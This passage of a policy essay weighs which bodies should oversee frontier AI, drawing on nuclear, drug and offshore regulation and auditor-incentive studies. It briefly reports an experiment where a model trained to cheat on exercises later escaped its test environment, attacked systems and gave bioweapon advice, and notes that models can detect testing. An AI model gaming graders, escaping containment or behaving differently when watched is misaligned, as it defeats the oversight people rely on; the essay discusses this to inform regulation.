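People who think a company's handling of current harms predicts its handling of catastrophic risks can point out that the same managers often make decisions about both. A dozen OpenAI employees reportedly warned about a user who seemed likely to hurt others, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company closed the account but didn't call the police, and eight months later the user killed eight people. OpenAI first said that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, then apologised and loosened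 the threshold. According to allegations in court filings from the New Mexico case, Mark Zuckerberg let minors use romantic chatbots despite repeated warnings from Meta's own staff. Meta calls this a selective reading of the documents. If these accounts are right, managers at both companies showed the same habit of ignoring warnings as those at Texas City and Fukushima, and there is no obvious reason why that habit would be limited to consumer products.

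Some tools can address both current and catastrophic harms. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its chatbot that flattered users too much, using a system that can quickly replace a model worldwide. A company would want the same system if it discovered that a model could help someone build a weapon.

AI may also have a technical link between small and large failures that ladders and pressure valves lack, because the same model handles many kinds of task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on biological weapons to score well with an automated grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Cheating on routine coding tasks could therefore be an early sign of something much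 worse. The experiment shows that such spillover can happen but not how often it does, because it was run by one company and used an unusually large amount of bad training.

One argument against using current harms as a predictor is that they depend partly on how many people use a product. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in some tragedies however careful its maker is, while a company that sells mostly to businesses will have few. Counting such harms would favour companies that avoid the public, and these are not obviously the ones that would keep a dangerous system under control. Mistral made a related complaint to Axios, saying that the Index penalises it for publishing models that others can adapt, although customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair point about where responsibility lies, but there is still a risk that customers will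 remove controls.

Critics can also argue that current harms and catastrophes have different causes. Grok's images came from a product that did what users asked, while a lost or stolen frontier model would be a failure of security or control, which better image filters would not prevent. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an overseer that punishes companies for consumer harms because it can count them may lead companies to move staff away from dangers it can't count. Nobody has measured whether this happens in AI companies.

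Separating the number of harms from the company's conduct resolves much of this disagreement. The number depends on users, testing and openness, so a high one is weak evidence about how a company would handle catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own staff, blames its users or announces a fix that doesn't work shows something about how it treats bad news, and having many customers doesn't excuse that. But outsiders usually learn about such conduct from lawsuits and leaks, so it is best documented at the companies with the most lawsuits. Outsiders have almost no evidence of DeepSeek's conduct beyond one incident, in which it left more than a million records open to anyone on the internet, closed the gap within about half an hour of being told, and never replied to the researchers who told it.

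## Choosing who oversees frontier AI

An overseer with legal powers could force even a company that discloses nothing voluntarily to hand over its records, so it matters which body gets those powers. Whoever chooses has to judge the candidates by their past work on other tasks or by how similar agencies have performed.

### The candidates

The American body closest to overseeing frontier AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration recently renamed it, using the president's preferred term for AI. It has relevant experience. In 2025 it found security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take control of the agent, and OpenAI fixed them. More recently it worked with the data company Scale on a test of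 the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISSI can't make a company submit a model. An executive order of June 2026 allows the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary. The White House finalised the vetting rules in August but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

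The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and two former officials say the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will move to the White House.

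The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is the best-funded of the specialist testers and has more than 100 technical staff. It has tested leading companies' models since 2024, but it too needs their consent. It had its own safety failure in August 2026.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Office could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

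The office has a small staff for such powers. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Anthropic alone reassigned nearly four times as many engineers in its security drive that spring.

Two older American agencies have some claim to oversee frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so it can already punish a company that lies about the safety of its products. But it usually acts after the harm has occurred, and its staff of somewhat over 1,000 also deals with mergers and scams. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, can test models using classified knowledge that is available to hardly anyone else. In 2025 it helped Anthropic build a filter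 that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

NNSA's record of guarding its sites is less reassuring. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences of a weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had grown used to false alarms and that some security cameras had been broken for months. Staff at Longford had grown used to alarms in much the same way.

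The outside auditors have no record yet because most of the companies haven't named them. In the White House accord of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each pledged that by 31 December they would hire an outside auditor, set up an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have a committee of independent directors review its compliance by then. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

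The last candidate, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, has only been proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want it to have a seat in the Cabinet and a board of expert advisers. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban on superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years.

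### Four positions

The White House has generally preferred not to create a new AI regulator. Its March 2026 policy framework promised innovation "without new regulatory bodies" and sought to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A 2023 British policy paper similarly left AI to the regulators of each industry. The best argument for this approach is that competence is often domain-specific. People who have spent years on nuclear secrets or bank runs will understand those dangers better than a general AI agency would. The weakness is that no existing agency is clearly responsible for some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

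Supporters of a specialist body disagree about how powerful it should be. Sanders and Casar want a department that can impose prohibitions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A more modest bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would put the existing testing centre into law and authorise money for it. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in June. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, which critics could treat as an argument for or against it.

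The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in September because Republicans controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats have since won both chambers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but President Trump could still veto the bill, and even some AI safety campaigners prefer something more measured.

A third group would separate everyday harms from catastrophic ones, as the EU has partly done. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that the Digital Services Act should be the main law for harms from how people use ChatGPT, such as those to children and elections, while the AI Act governs the underlying model. Different teams in the Commission enforce the two laws. Böswald sees this as the main remaining gap and wants the teams to connect their risk assessments.

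Separating the teams keeps complaints about chatbots from taking staff away from work on catastrophes, but the catastrophe team may then never hear how a company treated a consumer complaint. That team would want to know if a company had ignored its own employees' warnings about a violent user. Böswald therefore seems right to recommend allowing separate staffs as long as they share their files.

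The accord relies on the fourth approach, private auditors. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message as "police yourselves". Casar objects that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That slightly overstates the case, since American nuclear operators inspect one another, but they also have a government regulator.

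### What happened when governments split a regulator

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of playing down doubts among its own experts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving research and promotion to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

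Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and concluded that the NRC could not keep nuclear power acceptably safe with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. These findings are less surprising given that the NRC had started with the old agency's regulatory staff and rules.

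The NRC had also missed a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where workers would find a hole in the reactor lid in 2002. Operators misread the situation and cut off emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could be far worse, and an NRC inspector also raised concerns. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later.

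The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had a similar conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf of Mexico. Its record on honesty was already poor before the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general had reported that some of its royalty staff took gifts from the industry. After the blowout the department split the agency in three, and a separate safety bureau opened in October 2011.

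In 2016 Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster, and that its restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses. There has been no blowout on that scale in American waters since, but that is weak evidence of success. If such a disaster happened on average once in 40 years, the chance of 15 clean years without any improvement at all would be

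$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^{15} \approx 0.68$$

Britain handled the same problem differently after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy to an existing regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. The executive already required operators of hazardous sites on land to write a safety case, a document that identifies the main dangers and shows how the operator controls them. Cullen wanted the same for platforms. This is a good precedent for extending an existing agency's role if the agency has already done very similar work. It would support having NNSA test models for nuclear secrets, but not giving it the rest of frontier AI oversight.

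Splitting an agency removes a conflict of interest, which is worth doing. But in both American cases the weaknesses in staff and habits outlasted the split, and the break-up of Britain's Financial Services Authority hasn't clearly produced better results. These three cases can't show that splitting is useless, because nobody knows how the old agencies would have performed if governments had kept them intact.

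AI's overseers face much the same conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it that Congress tried to remove from nuclear oversight in 1974. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has innovation in its name. The EU's AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement, and fear of the economic cost has kept its parent, the European Commission, from deciding whether to regulate more strictly.

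### Copying the drug and nuclear regulators

Many proposals for AI borrow from agencies with good reputations. In 2016 the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that an agency license the most capable models. The approval system in the Sanders and Casar bill has elements of both drug and nuclear regulation.

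The FDA's most famous success came when it had fairly weak powers. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

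A different reviewer with the same powers might have let it through, so another country could have copied the statute without getting the same result. This is the main objection to borrowing an agency's design. The legal form is easy to copy, but the agency's record came from particular people and years of practice. The NRC's history also supports the objection. Its legal form stayed almost the same after Three Mile Island, but it demanded better training and control rooms and put more of its own inspectors at the plants.

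The legal form still mattered, because without the requirement to apply, Kelsey would have had nothing to refuse. But the same law had a harmful gap. It let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research without the agency's permission, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide that way before Congress closed the gap in 1962. The AI Act has a similar gap, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk notes that this made it unclear how far the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The Sanders and Casar bill's requirement to submit plans before development would come closer to covering such cases.

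The drug model might also fail for AI for a technical reason. Drug regulators rely on trials, which are good at finding harms that happen often. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the rule of three implies that it probably affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer the side effect, but doctors could notice the pattern and the regulator could withdraw the drug.

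Suppose that an AI regulator runs three million tests and never sees a model attempt something catastrophic. The upper bound is one attempt per million tasks. A model that performs 100 million tasks a day could still make

$$\frac{3}{3{,}000{,}000} \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

attempts a day, and one might be enough. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use. A pill can't tell whether it is in a trial, but a model can sometimes tell when somebody is testing it.

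Nuclear regulation suits rare disasters better, but it depends on engineers understanding reactors well enough to predict how they could fail. Nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities from its training plan, so an AI department would approve plans on much weaker evidence. Nuclear regulation can also be slow. Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which began commercial operation in 2023, is usually counted as the first reactor to go from application to operation under the NRC, although high costs and weak demand explain much of the long wait.

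Slowness would be a particular problem for the proposed department because the bill pauses advanced AI development until the department has rules in place. The NRC inherited experienced staff. A department that started with none would have to recruit them from CAISI or the AI companies while the industry pressed it to open quickly.

### Who pays the auditor

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the accord's reliance on independent assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Schellman could profit from an accreditation requirement.

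The FTC has tried a similar arrangement. After finding that Facebook had misled users about privacy, it made the company get an outside privacy assessment every two years from 2012. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and concluded in its report for the two years to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had known since late 2015 that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

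A randomised experiment on auditors' incentives provides better evidence than a single failure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. At about half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

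The accord uses the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat, since each AI company chooses its own auditor. Even honest auditors don't solve this. Suppose that five firms are available and that each has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a serious flaw. A firm chosen at random would overlook it 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five would overlook it is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

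so a company that could sound them all out and hire the most lenient would usually get a clean report. (This assumes that the firms' mistakes are independent.) The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. It is also much easier to re-measure smoke than the risk of losing control of a model. But an overseer could at least re-run some of an auditor's tests.

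The nuclear industry's self-policing suggests that private checks also need a regulator behind them. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants and grade them in confidence. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. Its pressure helped to push out the utility's senior executives only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. AI's private auditors would have no regulator of that kind behind them in the United States, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

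The most demanding duties under the EU's AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups and researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for evidence that others can verify instead of "institutional faith". The same standard should apply to the overseers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), addressed to the White House, makes that point about the unpublished testing framework, arguing that "public oversight of the government" is essential.

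### Six questions for two candidates

A practical way to compare overseers is to ask each the same questions. The table gives the answers for CAISI, which has tested models for longer, and the AI Office, which has more power. The last column rates how strong the evidence is that a good answer predicts good performance in a new kind of crisis.

| Question | CAISSI | EU AI Office | Evidence for asking |
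|---|---|---|---|
| How did it do at the most similar task? | Found flaws before attackers did, and the company fixed them | Has enforced the Act only since August 2026 | Strong for operators |
| How did it behave in an earlier crisis? | Hard to judge, since it has stopped publishing results | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 incidents | Strong for operators, if the crises are alike |
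| Does it learn from near misses? | No federal law makes companies report them to it | Companies must report serious incidents, but the Act generally exempts testing before release | Mixed |
| Does it report honestly? | Published evaluations, then stopped without a public explanation | Explains its powers, but would not say which model versions are available in the EU | Judgement |
| Is it independent? | Staff report informally to the White House | Belongs to a Commission that also promotes AI | Strong for paid auditors, judgement for agencies |
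| Does it have the technical staff? | $10 million a year and no permanent head | About 40 people in its safety unit | Judgement |

The first two ratings come mainly from the studies of banks and industrial accidents, where a record predicted later harm best when the later danger resembled the earlier one. Those studies covered operators, and applying them to overseers is a judgement, since nobody has followed a large number of regulators through the same crisis. The evidence on staff is not strong. It consists mostly of case histories, such as that of the research laboratory that made America's first COVID-19 tests, and few studies have tested whether having enough experts is necessary, although it seems obvious.

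The AI Office's response to the 2026 incidents is better than it might look. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, and that it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. But asking questions is easier than enforcing the rules. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is below the level he would like, and the office has not yet had to decide whether to take a popular model off the market.

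CAISSI does better on the first question, which has the most evidence behind it. But its testers did that work in earlier years, and the centre has since lost staff. An official who wanted to rely on its record would need to find out how many of those testers still work there.
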